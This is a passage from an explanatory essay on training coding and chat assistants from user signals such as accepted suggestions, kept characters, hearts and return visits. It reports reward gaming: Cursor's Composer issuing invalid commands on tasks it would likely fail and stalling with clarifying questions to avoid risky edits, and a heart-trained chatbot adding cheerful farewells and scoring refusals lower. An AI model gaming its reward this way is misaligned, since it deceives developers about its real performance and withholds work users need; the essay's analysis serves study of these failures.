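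In Liu and colleagues' model, a rater either judges a comparison carefully or tosses a coin. The company monitors a sample of the rater's judgments, using experts or checking the rater's consistency, and pays accordingly. It can offer a fixed bonus for passing a threshold or pay that rises linearly with measured quality.

Both schemes fall short of what the company could achieve if it saw quality directly. With n monitored judgments, the shortfall shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n for the straight-line scheme and 1/√(n log n) for the threshold scheme. Going from 100 judgments to 400 would therefore cut the first shortfall to about 25% of its size and the second to about 44%. The results are theoretical, though Liu and colleagues illustrate them with real preference data.

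Such bonuses could discourage raters from choosing at random but would do little about deferred costs. A rater who can't see the shop's other files and always picks the self-contained function would be perfectly consistent and earn the full bonus.

### Training on code that users accept or keep

Users of coding tools reveal some of their opinions just by working. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, trains its Tab feature on whether programmers accept the edits it suggests. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, gives a simplified version of the reward, with 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If p is the chance of acceptance, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

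0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model gains by making a suggestion only when p is above 25%. After training, it made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If both are relative changes, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before, with fewer interruptions.

That is a real benefit, but the user gives the signal by pressing one key. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source version that counts a suggestion as rejected unless the programmer accepts it within ten seconds. In that time, a programmer can recognize the line they were about to type, but can't search for another discount routine.

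GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that the company first designed Copilot, its coding assistant, to get the highest possible acceptance rate. It then realized that this could favor large numbers of short, simple suggestions, so it also started aiming for characters that programmers accept and keep. An early attempt at reinforcement learning instead produced longer code full of unnecessary comments.

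In *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026), a Microsoft team measures what users keep by counting the characters that remain 30 seconds or five minutes after acceptance. The team uses these counts to judge new versions in live experiments lasting 5 to 14 days. During training, a language model supplies the reward instead. The shop's trouble starts after eight months, long after both the counts and the experiments end.

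For the two discount functions, counting characters could even reward the wrong answer. Suppose A adds 900 characters and B, which reuses the old routine, adds 60. If the programmer keeps everything, A scores fifteen times as high because it duplicates that routine.

A longer period would help less than it seems, because code can survive when nobody has had a reason to look at it. The duplicated function would pass every check for eight months, until the discount rule changed. Good code can disappear sooner if the shop drops a feature or the programmer thinks of a better name.

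Cursor goes further with Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (March 2026), Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe turning users' responses into rewards and releasing a new version as often as every five hours. In a live test, the share of Composer's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. They report the persistence of edits as a test result and don't give the full formula for the reward.

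Composer also found two ways to avoid bad scores. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the model issued an invalid command, so the model learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that the model was making fewer edits and changed the reward. Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are less forgiving than a benchmark, so cheating shows up quickly. That is reasonable for an invalid command, but most feedback arrives within an hour, so users would not expose a duplicated routine nearly as fast.

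Users' comments, including complaints, can also be used for training. For *The Verification Horizon* (2026), the team behind Alibaba's Qwen language models labelled parts of coding conversations as positive, neutral or negative according to the user's feedback. A model trained towards the positive parts and away from the negative ones scored 59.8% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 54.2% after ordinary training on the same kind of data. On a private benchmark, it scored 28.1%, compared with 14.8%.

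Those large improvements support the team's view that users are the most faithful judges of what they wanted. But execution errors and misunderstandings made up 78% of the reasons for negative feedback, and users can notice both during the conversation. The tests that measured the gains don't cover later upkeep either.

### Hearts, thumbs and returning users

Chatbots leave no code behind, so their developers look at reactions and return visits. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a version of Meta's assistant partly on "Love" reactions, hearts that users can attach to a reply, because they wanted a quick signal that correlated with lasting satisfaction. In their data, users whose share of hearts on the first day was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active between days 8 and 14. The same difference in thumbs-up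 was associated with 5% higher odds.

The version trained most strongly on hearts received 28% more of them in a live test, but scored worse on helpfulness and safety. Training on hearts could also produce repeated farewells such as "Bye! Sending Love!" The reward model sometimes gave lower scores to justified refusals, because people rarely send a heart after a refusal.

The gain in hearts is weaker evidence of lasting satisfaction than it looks. People who give hearts on their first day may already like the service, so persuading others to give one may not make them stay. Hearts also appear on only about 0.1% of messages, so a 28% increase adds about 0.03 percentage points. Even if hearts did cause people to stay, the same figures would imply that the odds of staying rose by roughly 0.02%. Han and colleagues could have trained on return visits directly, but they warn that very long-term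 signals are much harder to predict from individual replies.

Another Meta team decided against training directly on such signals. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) reports that users often gave their thumbs-up to a concrete answer rather than to the early clarifying question that led to it. A model trained to predict thumbs-up therefore scored long answers higher than questions. Users also tended to react at the end of a conversation, where thanks and flattery are common. The team used the predictions only as one of several scores for ranking sample answers.

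Composer learned to ask too many questions, while the thumbs-up model undervalued them. A question's usefulness depends on what its answer changes, which neither signal measured. In the job case, a rater would probably give the thumbs-up to the warm yes rather than to the questions about the company's money.

Measuring satisfaction by return visits would count users as satisfied even when they come back because an earlier answer caused them trouble. The programmer might come back after eight months for help with the two discount routines, and the user who lost the new job might return every day for help with applications.

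| Signal | When the developer records it | A cheap way to score well | A cost it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted suggestion | Within seconds | Suggest only short, obvious code | Any fault found after the keypress |
| Kept characters | After 30 seconds or five minutes | Write more code than necessary | Merging the duplicated routine |
| Reaction to an agent's edit | Mostly within an hour | Ask questions to avoid risky edits | Trouble after the session ends |
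| Heart or thumbs-up | During or just after the conversation | Be cheerful and agree | A job lost seven months later |
| Return visit | On another day, or in the second week | Cause problems that bring people back | Losses to people who never used the assistant |

### Longer windows and other people's losses

Developers have a technical reason to prefer quick signals. Jain explains that Cursor's training method needs examples from the current version of the model, because an older version might have made different suggestions. Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version of Tab and collect the data for the next step. If Composer changed every five hours, it would go through more than 1,100 versions before the shop's discount rule changed, and the results would apply to a version no longer in use.

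Old outcomes could still train a reward model, since a duplicated routine causes much the same trouble whoever wrote it. A developer could collect past changes to many projects, record which ones led to expensive repairs within two years, and train a model to recognize similar changes. The model could then score a new function immediately, taking into account some of the later problems that raters don't foresee. But it would probably miss new kinds of trouble and penalize code that just happened to be near a bug.

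A long experiment would avoid having to trace each fault. The developer could randomly give some shops one version of the assistant and others a different one, then compare their repair work a year later. Random assignment would separate the effect of the assistant as a whole from the effects of bad luck and clumsy colleagues. It wouldn't show which of the thousands of suggestions had caused the repairs, or which rater had approved that kind of suggestion.

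Losses that fall on somebody else are the hardest to include. With permission, a coding tool could use the shop's records of code changes to detect that a colleague had merged the two routines, even if that colleague never used the assistant. It still wouldn't detect the customers who noticed a different price on the invoice and went to another shop.
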